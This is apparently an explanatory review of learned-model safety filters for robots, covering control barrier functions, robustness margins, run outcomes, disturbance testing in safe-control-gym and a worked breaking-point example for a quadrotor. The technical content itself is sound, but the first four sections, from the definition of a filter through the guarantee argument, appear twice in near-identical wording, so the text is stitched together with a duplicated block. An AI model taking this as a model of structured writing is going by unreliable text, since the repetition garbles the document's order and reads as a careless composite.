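# Stress-testing learned-model safety filters in robotics, and how their failures are reported

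## What a learned-model safety filter does and how it can fail

A safety filter is a module between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller that performs the task, which engineers call the nominal controller, proposes an action many times a second. The filter checks each action against stated limits, such as a minimum distance to a wall, and changes the action if it predicts that the robot would break one. Breaking a limit is called a constraint violation.

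The filter can check the nominal controller's proposed actions regardless of how the controller chooses them. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, point out that the same filter could check a program that learns by trial and error or a student driver. Most of the demand for filters comes from learned controllers. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) can produce very capable robot behaviour, but Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list its built-in guarantees in the most common case as "none intrinsic". A filter is one way to add a guarantee from outside the controller.

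To predict danger, the filter needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave. In a learned-model safety filter, that model is fitted wholly or partly to data. It tends to predict well in conditions like those in its training data but can be badly wrong in others. A difference from the training conditions is called a distribution shift. Researchers stress-test filters by deliberately creating such shifts, in simulators and on real robots, and recording what goes wrong.

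### One control step

At each step, the filter receives the robot's current state $x_t$ (such as its position and speed) and the proposed action $u_t^{\text{nom}}$. The model $\hat f$ predicts the next state for any candidate action. The filter then picks the candidate closest to the proposed action among those whose predicted next state meets a safety condition. If the proposed action meets the condition, the robot carries it out unchanged.

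In many filters the condition comes from a control barrier function (CBF), usually written $h$. It is zero or positive on the safe set, the states in which the filter should keep the robot, and negative outside. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, write the filter as an optimisation:

$$u_t = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_t^{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\hat f(x_t,u)) - c \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

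The candidate $u$ can be any action the motors can deliver. The parameter $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, sets how fast the robot may use up its remaining safety. With $\gamma = 0.2$, $h$ may fall by at most a fifth per step. The robustness margin $c \ge 0$ allows for model error.

Suppose a slow wheeled robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall, and $h$ is its distance to the wall minus 0.5 m. When the robot is 1.5 m away, $h = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $c = 0.05$, the predicted $h$ must be at least 0.85, so the robot can move at most 15 cm closer in this step. If the nominal controller proposes a speed that would bring it 30 cm closer, the filter halves the speed.

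Distance alone works as $h$ only because this robot can stop almost at once. A heavy vehicle two metres from a wall at motorway speed has not yet violated a constraint, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Schoellig and colleagues give this as the reason for the whole construction, since the safe set has to exclude states that satisfy every constraint but lead unavoidably to a violation. A proper CBF for a heavy vehicle therefore has to include its braking distance, and such a function is hard to find for a complicated robot.

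Predictive safety filters avoid the search for a good $h$ by planning several steps ahead. The 2018 filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger looks for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The sequence must respect all limits along the way and end in a small terminal set where a simple controller is known to keep the robot safe. Only the first action reaches the motors, and the filter plans again at the next step. If it then finds no new plan, it follows what remains of the last one. To allow for an uncertain model, the filter surrounds the plan with a tube that widens with every predicted step and keeps the tube inside the limits. This takes more computation than a CBF filter, because the robot must solve a multi-step planning problem at every step instead of a one-step problem.

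### Where learning enters

Schoellig and colleagues write the model as the sum of a known part from physics and a part that engineers learn from data. If nothing is known in advance, the known part is zero and the whole model comes from data. More often the physics is roughly right and the learned part corrects it, such as by adding drag or motor lag that the textbook equations leave out. An advantage of a correction is that engineers can limit how wrong it can be by limiting its size, though the limit is itself an assumption.

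The safety function can also be learned. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes learned safety critics, networks trained on past failures to estimate how likely a proposed action is to lead to failure. The filter blocks actions with a high estimate. Such a critic may need only a yes-or-no label for each failure, but the review places these methods at the lowest of its three levels of safety, where the robot is encouraged to respect its limits but not guaranteed to do so. Latent safety filters also replace the physical coordinates with the internal state of a world model learned from images.

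Several studies put a hand-built geometric filter around a neural network. Only the nominal controller is learned in these systems, so the results are relevant to how filters behave in general but provide little evidence about errors in a learned model.

### What the guarantee rests on

Trakas and colleagues define the barrier loss $Y_t$ as the amount by which $h$ at the next real state falls short of the prediction, or zero if it does not fall short. Suppose the loss stays within the margin, $Y_t \le c$. Then

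$$h(x_{t+1}) \ \ge\ h(\hat f(x_t,u_t)) - Y_t \ \ge\ h(\hat f(x_t,u_t)) - c \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t).$$

As long as $Y_t \le c$ at every step and the filter can find an action, a nonnegative $h(x_t)$ is followed by a nonnegative $h(x_{t+1})$, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. This argument requires a bound only on the error in predicted $h$ in the unfavourable direction, not a model that is accurate in general. Distribution shift can raise that error, for example when the robot lifts a heavier load, crosses a floor with less friction, has worn joints or a dirty sensor, or meets people who move differently from those in the data.

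If a polished floor makes the wheeled robot slide 3 cm further than predicted, it ends the step at $h = 0.82$, still above the required 0.8. A 15 cm slide reduces $h$ to 0.70, which breaks the barrier condition, but the robot is 1.2 m from the wall and has violated no constraint. So a loss above $c$ removes the guarantee without necessarily causing harm, and a run without violations is weak evidence that the margin was large enough. Small errors can do more damage if they persist. If the robot slides 6 cm too far at every step while the controller keeps driving it towards the wall, $h$ gradually falls to $(0.05 - 0.06)/0.2 = -0.05$, and the robot comes to rest 5 cm inside the forbidden zone.

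A larger margin $c$ restricts the robot more. Even with a perfect model, the same robot pushed towards the wall stops at $h = c/\gamma = 0.25$, a quarter of a metre short of the real limit, so it can never reach a charging point 60 cm from the wall. If $c$ is large enough, no available action meets the condition at some states.

Engineers therefore try to estimate the error from data, but shift can make that estimate unreliable along with the prediction. Gaussian processes, a common kind of learned model, estimate their own uncertainty, but Trakas and colleagues note that this estimate is only as good as the model's assumptions. Calibrating the margin on recorded errors is circular, because the margin changes the filter's actions, which change the states the robot visits and therefore the errors. Their method starts with a cautious margin and shrinks it as evidence accumulates during operation,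 but someone must still know at the start a single margin large enough for every state.

Some guarantees are also weaker than they sound. Trakas and colleagues aim to bound the probability of breaking the barrier condition at each step. If that bound were 1 per cent and the steps were independent, a robot making ten decisions a second could have a chance as low as 0.24 per cent of getting through a minute without breaking the condition. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 definition sets the probability for all time steps together, which is a much stronger guarantee, so the two probabilities are not comparable.

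The derivation also assumes that the current state is known, but in practice it is an estimate from sensor data. According to *Physical AI*, a survey of the wider field, a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

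## What a learned-model safety filter does and how it can fail

A safety filter is a module that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. The controller that performs the task, called the nominal controller, chooses an action many times a second. The filter checks each action against stated limits, such as a minimum distance to a wall, and changes the action if it predicts that the robot would break one. Breaking a limit is called a constraint violation.

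The filter does not depend on how the nominal controller produces its proposals. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) points out that the same filter could check either a student driver or a program that learns by trial and error. Much of the interest in filters comes from learned controllers. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) can handle robots that are hard to control by other means, but *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". A filter is a way to add a guarantee from outside the controller.

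A safety filter needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave in order to predict danger. In a learned-model safety filter, engineers fit that model wholly or partly to data. The model tends to predict well in conditions similar to its training data but can be badly wrong in others. A difference between training conditions and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift. Researchers stress-test filters by deliberately creating these shifts, in simulators and on real robots, and recording what goes wrong.

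### One control step

At each step the filter receives the robot's current state $x_t$ (position, speed and so on) and the proposed action $u_t^{\text{nom}}$. The model $\hat f$ predicts the next state for any candidate action. The filter picks the candidate closest to the proposed action among those whose predicted next state meets a safety condition. If the proposed action is among them, the robot carries it out unchanged.

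In many filters the condition comes from a control barrier function (CBF), usually written $h$. It is zero or positive on the safe set, the states in which the filter should keep the robot, and negative outside. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, write the filter as an optimisation:

$$u_t = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u_t^{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\hat f(x_t,u)) - c \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

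The candidate $u$ ranges over the actions the motors can deliver. The parameter $\gamma$, above 0 and at most 1, sets how fast the robot may use up its remaining safety. With $\gamma = 0.2$, $h$ may fall by at most a fifth per step. The robustness margin $c \ge 0$ allows for model error.

For example, a slow wheeled robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall, and $h$ is its distance to the wall minus 0.5 m. When the robot is 1.5 m away, $h = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $c = 0.05$, the predicted $h$ must be at least 0.85, so the robot may move at most 15 cm closer in this step. If the nominal controller proposes a speed that would bring it 30 cm closer, the filter halves the speed.

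Distance alone works as $h$ only because this robot can stop almost at once. A heavy vehicle two metres from a wall at motorway speed has not yet violated a constraint, but it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. Schoellig and colleagues base their account of safety on the fact that some states satisfy every constraint but still lead unavoidably to a violation, so the safe set must exclude them. A proper CBF for a heavy vehicle therefore has to include its braking distance, and finding such a function for a complicated robot is hard.

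Predictive safety filters avoid searching for a good $h$ by planning several steps ahead. The 2018 filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger looks for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, respects all limits along the way and ends in a terminal set where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. The robot carries out only the first action, and the filter plans again at the next step. If it then finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last one. To allow for an uncertain model, the filter surrounds the plan with a tube that widens further into the future, and keeps the tube inside the limits. This takes more computation than the CBF filter, because the robot must solve a multi-step planning problem at every step instead of a one-step problem.

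### Where learning enters

Schoellig and colleagues write the model as the sum of a part based on prior knowledge and a part learned from data. With no prior knowledge, the first part is zero and the whole model is learned from data. When the known physics is roughly right, the learned part corrects it, for instance by adding drag or motor lag that the textbook equations leave out.

The safety function can also be learned. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes safety critics, learned functions that estimate how likely a proposed action is to end in failure. The filter blocks actions with a high estimated risk. Some critics need only yes-or-no failure labels, but the review places them at the lowest of its three levels of safety, where methods encourage the robot to respect its limits but don't guarantee that it will. Latent safety filters, which work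 on the internal state of a world model learned from images, also don't need physical coordinates.

Some researchers put a hand-built geometric filter around a neural-network nominal controller. Only the controller is learned in this setup, so their results show how filters behave in general but not how errors in a filter's learned model affect it.

### What the guarantee rests on

Trakas and colleagues define the barrier loss $Y_t$ as the amount by which $h$ at the next real state falls short of the prediction, or zero if it does not fall short. Suppose the loss stays within the margin, $Y_t \le c$. Then

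$$h(x_{t+1}) \ \ge\ h(\hat f(x_t,u_t)) - Y_t \ \ge\ h(\hat f(x_t,u_t)) - c \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t).$$

If $h(x_t)$ is nonnegative, so is $h(x_{t+1})$. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there as long as the filter can find an action and the true $h$ falls below the predicted $h$ by no more than $c$ at every step. The model does not have to be accurate in other respects. Distribution shift raises this shortfall, for example when the robot lifts a heavier load, crosses a floor with less friction, runs on worn joints, relies on a dirty sensor or meets people who move unlike those in the data.

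If a polished floor lets the wheeled robot slide 3 cm further than predicted, it ends the step at $h = 0.82$, still above the required 0.8. A 15 cm slide leaves it at 0.70, which breaks the barrier condition, but the robot is still 1.2 m from the wall, so it has violated no constraint. A loss above $c$ therefore removes the guarantee without necessarily causing harm, and a run without violations is weak evidence that the margin was large enough. Smaller errors can do more damage if they persist. If every step ends 6 cm nearer the wall than predicted while the controller keeps pushing that way, $h$ falls towards $(0.05 - 0.06)/0.2 = -0.05$, which is 5 cm inside the forbidden zone.

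A larger margin $c$ makes the filter more restrictive even when the model is perfect. With no model error, the same robot pushed towards the wall stops at $h = c/\gamma = 0.25$, a quarter of a metre short of the real limit, so it can never reach a charging point 60 cm from the wall. If $c$ is large enough, no available action meets the condition at some states.

Engineers therefore try to estimate the error from data, but distribution shift can make both the estimate and the model's prediction unreliable. Gaussian processes, a common kind of learned model, estimate their own uncertainty, though Trakas and colleagues note that this estimate relies on a well-calibrated model. Calibrating the margin on recorded errors is circular, because the margin changes the filter's actions, which change the states the robot visits, which affect the errors. The method Trakas and colleagues propose starts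 with a cautious margin and reduces it as evidence accumulates during operation, but it still requires knowing at the start one margin large enough for every state.

Guarantees also differ in the period they cover. Trakas and colleagues aim to bound the probability of breaking the barrier condition at each step. If that probability were 1 per cent and the steps were independent, a robot making ten decisions a second would have about a 0.24 per cent chance of getting through a minute without breaking the condition. Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 definition sets one probability for all time steps together, which is a much stronger guarantee for the same probability.

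The derivation also assumes that the current state is known, but a real robot has to estimate its state from sensors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the wider field, lists requirements for a filter, including fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, corrective actions that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### What can happen in a run

A run is one execution from start to end. At each step of it, one of six things can happen.

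| Outcome | The proposed action | What the filter does | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pass | Safe | Passes it | No violation |
| Correct intervention | Unsafe | Overrides it in time | No violation |
| Needless intervention | Safe | Overrides it | No violation, but the task may suffer |
| Missed danger | Unsafe | Passes it | A violation, perhaps several steps later |
| Infeasibility | Safe or unsafe | Finds no action that meets its condition | Depends on the fallback |
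| Late intervention | No action is safe any more | Overrides it | A violation |

A learned model does direct harm when it makes the filter miss a danger. Brunke and colleagues warn that errors in learning can lead a filter to apply "falsely certified control inputs", actions that pass the check only because the prediction is wrong. Late interventions often come from the same kind of error slightly earlier in the run. A robot moving at 2 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² on a dry floor needs one metre to stop, and on a floor that halves its braking it needs two. A filter whose model was learned on the dry floor may start braking 1.1 m from an obstacle, which is soon enough according to its prediction, but the collision is already certain. Slow computation has a similar effect, since at that speed the robot covers 10 cm during every 50 ms of delay. If failures are counted by run, each of these cases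 is one filter failure, meaning a run with a violation while the filter was active, and the count doesn't show which step went wrong.

A safety filter can intervene needlessly even with a good model. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) traces many needless interventions to the way some filters check safety, which is by testing whether a backup manoeuvre would work. For example, a robot crossing a corridor ahead of a moving trolley might be safe if it keeps going but unsafe if it stops halfway. A filter that tests only "one more step, then stop" would block the crossing. The review finds that a method called gatekeeper, which also tests switching to the backup later, lets the nominal controller act in every state where the one-step check does, and possibly in more.

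Researchers can call an override needless only if they know what would have happened without it. In a simulator, they can run the nominal controller unfiltered and note where the filter would have intervened. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, using a simulated arm controlled by a neural network. A metal object held near both terminals of a battery could short it, but one held near a single terminal is harmless. At a margin of 20 mm, a rule that matched this hazard would have rejected 0.2 per cent of the steps, while a conventional keep-out zone around each terminal would have rejected 10.9 per cent. At 40 mm, the figures were 3.7 and 41.9 per cent. Most of the difference is needless intervention by construction, because the keep-out zones also cover harmless states. This judgement is harder to make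 on a real robot, which cannot be restarted from exactly the same state.

Designers can easily hide infeasibility by adding a slack variable, which lets the optimisation break its own safety condition at a penalty so that the solver always returns something. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) gives a principled version of this. Because minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail, it adds a second problem that always has a solution and steers the robot back towards states where the original filter works. Cao and colleagues openly report that, with one of their four fallback strategies, the filter found no adequate correction in 9.0 per cent of interventions and held the arm still instead.

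A filter that always stops a wheeled robot among fixed obstacles will score perfectly if violations are the only measure, but the robot will never get anywhere. Less extreme versions of this problem occur in practice. Cao and colleagues found that holding the arm still whenever the filter rejected an action cut the share of completed tasks by 0.281 to 0.302 compared with moving away from the terminals, and did not reduce the hazard. They could see this because they report task success, hazard rate and intervention rate separately. Their filter uses exact geometry from the simulator, so the result is about fallback actions, not learned models.

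A robot can also get stuck without any stop command. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that a CBF filter can create resting points on the edge of the safe set, where it cancels the nominal controller's push and the robot stops without violating any safety constraint. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe a worse case, in which the filter satisfies its one constraint while other parts of the robot's state grow without bound.

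Even the violation count depends on how the experimenter defines the hazard. When Cao and colleagues rescored the same episodes with a looser definition, within 50 mm of both terminals instead of 20 mm, the ranking of two rules reversed. The rule matched to the danger now had a hazard rate of 0.547, compared with 0.438 for the conventional keep-out rule.

### Testing, verification and proof

Papers on safety filters mix three kinds of support. The first is proof, which derives a conclusion from assumptions. The chain of inequalities above is a proof that covers every robot, model and floor for which the loss stays within $c$, but it doesn't show whether the loss does so on a particular floor. When a filter with a correct proof fails on a real robot, one of the proof's assumptions was false in that case.

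Verification checks by computation that a particular filter has a property at every state in a stated region, for a stated model. For example, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses a grid to compute the states from which a robot can still avoid every violation. Kim and colleagues used it on a point mass with four state variables and plotted their three filters against the result, a rare comparison that shows how much of the truly safe region each filter recovers. The method scales poorly. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables need 100 million points, and twelve, a usual number for a drone, need $10^{24}$. The result also holds only for the model used in the computation, so a robot can still crash after its filter has been fully verified on a learned model. Schoellig and colleagues also use "verify" for a filter's check of each proposed action, which is much narrower.

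Testing means running the filter under chosen conditions and recording the outcomes. It is the only one of the three that can involve the real robot, and it can expose a false assumption that no calculation would reveal. It covers only the conditions tested, so the choice of conditions matters a great deal. Testers can pick them by hand, draw them at random or have a program search for the worst ones. The search is guided by a robustness value, a signed number that measures how far each run was from breaking its specification. Brunke and colleagues found in 2021 that papers on certifying learned controllers still relied mostly on simulation, although they included a larger share of real-robot experiments than the review's other two groups of papers.

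## Disturbance injection in safe-control-gym and similar simulators

In a simulator, researchers can change one condition at a time, repeat a run exactly and crash the robot without damaging hardware. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source simulator for comparing safe controllers, from textbook control to reinforcement learning. It has built-in ways to disturb the robot, and several later papers on safety filters use it.

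### How safe-control-gym works

The simulator covers three systems. The cart-pole is a cart on a rail with a pole hinged to its top, and the cart must keep moving to hold the pole up. The 1D quadrotor is a drone that moves only up and down. The 2D quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and must tilt to go sideways. All three are unstable, so they need constant control. The controller must either hold a position or follow a path, such as a circle or a figure of eight. The Bullet physics engine computes the motion in one-millisecond steps and still runs 10 to 20 times faster than real time.

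Most reinforcement learning simulators return only numerical values for the current state and reward. safe-control-gym also gives the controller the robot's equations of motion in symbolic form, which a model-based filter needs to work out how an action will change $h$. For the 1D quadrotor the equation is $\ddot z = T/m - g$, where $z$ is the height, $T$ the thrust, $m$ the mass and $g$ gravity. An experimenter can set the mass in the controller's equation to differ from the simulated drone's by an exact amount, then see how much of the resulting model error a learned correction removes.

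Constraints take the form $c^j(x_i,u_i) \le 0$, where $x_i$ and $u_i$ are the state and action at step $i$. This sign convention is the reverse of the one used for $h$. The simulator evaluates every constraint at every step and returns the result with the state, so even single-step violations appear in the log.

There are five kinds of perturbation:

| What changes | How the simulator changes it | What it could stand for |
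|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Draws it from a stated distribution | A robot that starts off balance |
| Inertial parameters | Draws the masses and pole length, or the drone's mass and moment of inertia, from stated distributions | An extra payload |
| Action | Adds white noise, a step or an impulse to the command | A worn motor |
| Observation | Adds white noise, a step or an impulse to the state that the controller receives | A badly calibrated sensor |
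| External force | Pushes the body inside the physics engine | Wind or a knock |

White noise adds a new random error at every time step, a step disturbance is an offset that starts at some moment and stays, and an impulse is a short kick. Each perturbation also affects the filter at a different point. A wrong mass makes the filter's predictions inaccurate, an observation disturbance makes it check a state the robot is not in, and an action disturbance changes the action after the filter has checked it.

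The experimenter writes the system, task, constraints and disturbances into one configuration file, which another laboratory can use to set up the same test.

### The 2021 experiments

Yuan and colleagues included two learned filters. The first, a safety layer, is a network trained in advance to predict how each action will affect the constraints. It needs no equations, and it replaces a reinforcement-learning controller's action with the nearest one predicted to satisfy the constraints. The second is a CBF filter that starts from the given equations and uses a network to correct the error in the predicted rate of change of $h$. The comparison also included PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and GP-MPC, a controller that plans ahead with a model corrected by a Gaussian process. GP-MPC is not a filter, but it tightens its constraints where the model is uncertain.

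GP-MPC and the learned CBF began with a prior model whose parameters were "overestimated by 150%". Read literally, this means 2.5 times the true values, but the paper also labels one controller "150%", which could mean 1.5 times. Repeating the test would require checking the configuration file. In the cart-pole task, GP-MPC learned to correct for the error and closely matched a standard controller that had the true parameters. PPO and another reinforcement-learning algorithm, SAC, needed roughly 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match GP-MPC's performance before any training.

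The paper measures safety as the share of time each method spent in violation, and plots it against the amount of training data without giving a table of values. GP-MPC and the learned CBF needed far less data than PPO with a safety layer to reduce violations, but the three were about equal after training. Plain PPO also improved but stayed worse than GP-MPC and the learned CBF. These results support a ranking of the methods, but the share of time in violation doesn't show how many runs had a violation or how bad each violation was.

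Yuan and colleagues also gave the 2D quadrotor a path that no controller could follow without violating the constraints. GP-MPC stayed within the constraints by tracking the path less accurately, while PPO with a safety layer struggled to balance tracking and safety. This design is useful for testing filters because it forces them to act, which can expose their failures.

Both of these experiments vary the method or its training data but keep the robot the same, so they test whether learning can correct a bad prior model, not whether the corrected model still works under a distribution shift. The researchers tested shift in a separate sweep on the cart-pole, varying the length of the pole and the strength of white noise on the force that moves the cart. That sweep covers five controllers: LQR (a textbook controller based on a linear model), GP-MPC, PPO, a version of PPO trained on poles of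 varying length, and RAP, which trains against a population of simulated opponents that push the robot.

The sweep tests other controllers on a changed robot but leaves out both learned filters. The paper therefore shows how the filters perform only on an unchanged robot, although performance on a changed one matters most for a safety filter.

The sweep still suggests that a filter may tolerate one kind of perturbation but not another. RAP handled input noise well, as expected from its training, but was less robust to a changed pole length. LQR and GP-MPC were less affected by pole length than the model-free methods.

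### Sweeps since 2022

Glossop (2022) ran a much larger set of sweeps on the cart-pole in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*. Glossop applied white noise, steps, impulses, sawtooth waves and triangle waves to the action, the observation and the external force, and raised each from low levels until controllers failed to balance the pole, with 25 runs per level. Steps degraded performance far more than white noise. An impulse on the observations had no effect even at very high values, possibly because it lasted only two time steps.

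PPO with a safety layer looked competitive in 2021 and was on the original list, but Glossop dropped it because it performed poorly even without disturbance. The layer could satisfy only one constraint at a time, and the set-up had two, on the cart's position and the pole's angle, so correcting for one could violate the other. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also reported that this method, under its other name "safe explorer", did not converge on its tasks, again before any disturbance was applied.

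Glossop's sweeps measured reward but not constraint violations. The reward score was also flawed because it divided a run's return by the number of time steps the run lasted, and a run ends early if the pole falls. Under large step disturbances, SAC scored higher than the other controllers, which Glossop attributes to SAC failing quickly and so having its return divided by fewer time steps. As an invented example, suppose each time step earns between 0 and 1, depending on how close the system is to its goal. A controller that earns 0.8 per time step and drops the pole after 10 steps scores 0.8, while one that keeps the pole up slightly off centre for all 250 steps and earns 0.6 per step scores 0.6.

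Computing time can't explain why nobody ran a disturbance sweep on the filters. According to Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym* entry, which reproduces the project's documentation, the cart-pole simulation runs at about 22 times real time with constraints and disturbances switched on. At that speed, 25 runs of five simulated seconds take less than six seconds, plus whatever time the filter's own optimisation needs. The entry also lists a predictive filter, a CBF and a neural-network CBF, so the filters are still in the package.

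Most later work with the simulator has studied other questions. A University of Toronto thesis, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, tests constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer, but for model-free reinforcement learning. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) and *Safety Filtering While Training* do test filters, in safe-control-gym and on a real Crazyflie, a small drone. The researchers ran system-identification trajectories, compared each real state with the prediction, and used the largest difference as the filter's bound on model error. This bound covers only the conditions of those trajectories, so an added payload could push the error past it.

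*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) presents the closest thing to a newer learned filter tested in safe-control-gym. The filter learns a model that is linear in a larger set of variables computed from the state, and takes its margin from the 95th percentile of the model's errors on 2,000 held-out transitions. On the cart-pole, it had no violations, while SAC without a filter violated constraints on 23 to 35 per cent of steps. On the 2D quadrotor, it had violations on 0.4 per cent of steps, but unfiltered SAC had them on only 0.6 per cent when holding position, so the position-holding task hardly tests the filter.

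The cart-pole result is also weaker evidence about the filter than it looks. Kushwaha and Biron trained the controller to propose actions that the filter would accept. By the end of training on the path-following task, the filter changed only about 0.02 per cent of actions, so the clean record is mostly due to the controller. Their experiments vary the task, the method and the filter's settings, but not the robot's mass or the disturbances. They concede that the problem with margins calibrated on recorded errors applies to theirs, since the errors come from random runs. Varying the mass and disturbances would have shown how much this matters.

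Elsewhere, researchers have started to perturb robots that have a safety filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a run-time safety module that used a nominal model on systems with 0.7 and 1.3 times the nominal mass. On a pendulum with a safety margin of 1.9 degrees, the lighter mass raised interventions to about 30 per cent of steps, with a spread of 25 points, and the heavier mass gave 5 per cent. A quadrotor with a 9-degree margin stayed at or below 0.2 per cent in both cases. Testing two masses shows that the pendulum is sensitive to the change, but doesn't locate the mass at which either system would fail.

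*CALOS* (2026) perturbs the initial state instead. Its quadrotor starts far from its path, at an offset not used in training, and must keep its roll and pitch under 60 degrees. Across 200 episodes, violations with one version of the safety layer lasted at most three consecutive steps, all at the start of the run. With a comparison method, the drone tipped as far as 180 degrees and violations lasted up to 27 consecutive steps. Reporting the duration and size of violations is more informative than only counting them, but *CALOS* tests just one offset, so again the results don't show how violations change with its size.

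Some tests that look like disturbance tests degrade the nominal controller without disturbing the robot. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds noise of different mean values to the proposed action before the filter receives it, with 100 episodes per setting. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) drives its simulated drone with a constant command that would cause a collision in every run without the filter. Tests like these make the filter intervene often, unlike the cart-pole test of Kushwaha and Biron. But filters are designed to correct bad proposals, and the model inside the filter may still be perfectly accurate, so these tests should not count as substitutes for tests that disturb the robot.

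No published sweep seems to increase a physical perturbation until one of the learned filters from the 2021 paper fails.

### Finding the breaking point

The 1D quadrotor is simple enough to work out by hand what such a sweep would find. Suppose the drone descends at 3 m/s and its maximum thrust is twice the weight it is assumed to have. At full thrust a drone of the assumed mass decelerates at $2g - g = g$ and needs

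$$d = \frac{v^2}{2g} = \frac{9}{2 \times 9.81} \approx 0.46 \text{ m}$$

to stop. The filter adds a 10 per cent buffer and applies full thrust when the drone is 1.1 times this distance, or about 0.50 m, above the floor.

Now let the true mass be $r$ times the assumed one. The same thrust gives a deceleration of $g(2/r - 1)$, and the drone stops in time only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2g(2/r-1)} \le 1.1\,\frac{v^2}{2g}, \quad \text{so} \quad r \le \frac{2 \times 1.1}{1.1 + 1} \approx 1.048.$$

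The speed cancels out, so a 10 per cent buffer in distance covers an error of less than 5 per cent in mass at any speed of descent.

| True mass ÷ assumed mass | Deceleration | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.50 g | Stops 20 cm above the floor |
| 0.9 | 1.22 g | Stops 13 cm above the floor |
| 1.0 | 1.00 g | Stops 5 cm above the floor |
| 1.05 | 0.90 g | Hits the floor at 0.2 m/s |
| 1.1 | 0.82 g | Hits the floor at 0.9 m/s |
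| 1.2 | 0.67 g | Hits the floor at 1.5 m/s |
| 1.3 | 0.54 g | Hits the floor at 1.9 m/s |

Suppose a paper reports only a filter's average success rate over randomly drawn masses. The same filter succeeds in 98 per cent of runs if the masses are drawn uniformly within 5 per cent of the assumed mass, 74 per cent if they are within 10 per cent, and 58 per cent if they are within 30 per cent. The average depends on the range the tester picks, and a range of 4 per cent gives a success rate of 100 per cent. The breaking point, 1.048 times the assumed mass, is the same for any range that includes it, and a user can compare it directly with the payload they plan to carry.

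It also shows designers how much a larger buffer would help. If the buffer factor is $k$ instead of 1.1, the breaking point is $2k/(k+1)$. To survive a drone 20 per cent heavier than modelled, $k$ must be 1.5, so the filter has to start braking at 0.69 m. No buffer is enough at $r = 2$, because full thrust then only balances the weight.

An overestimated mass is harmless in this example. If the filter assumes 2.5 times the true mass, then $r = 0.4$, the deceleration is $4g$, and the drone stops in a quarter of the nominal distance. A single test with an inflated prior model, like the one in 2021, could therefore miss the dangerous direction. The dangerous direction depends on the robot, since the pendulum in *Learning When to Act* needed more interventions when it was lighter. In the same paper, a fixed controller failed at the nominal mass and succeeded at 1.3 times that mass. A sweep should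 therefore cover both sides of the nominal value with a coarse grid before refining around one boundary, or it may miss a second failure region.

With random noise, the boundary is no longer sharp, so it is natural to report the violation rate at each noise level and the first level at which that rate exceeds a threshold chosen before the test.

### The Real-World RL Suite and Safety-Gymnasium

Two other simulators that come up often in this literature differ from safe-control-gym in what they let a tester disturb. The Real-World RL Suite comes from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, comes from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The table is based on what is listed in the paper that introduced each simulator.

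| | safe-control-gym | Real-World RL Suite | Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Cart-pole, quadrotors | Cart-pole, walker, quadruped, humanoid | Wheeled and legged robots, robot hands |
| Masses, lengths, friction | Masses, lengths and inertia | Also joint damping and contact friction | Not listed |
| Noise on actions and observations | Yes, plus steps and impulses | Yes | Not listed |
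| Delays | Not listed | Up to 20 steps in the tests | Not listed |
| Stuck or dropped sensors | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| External forces | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Moving obstacles | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Symbolic equations for the controller | Yes | No | Not listed |

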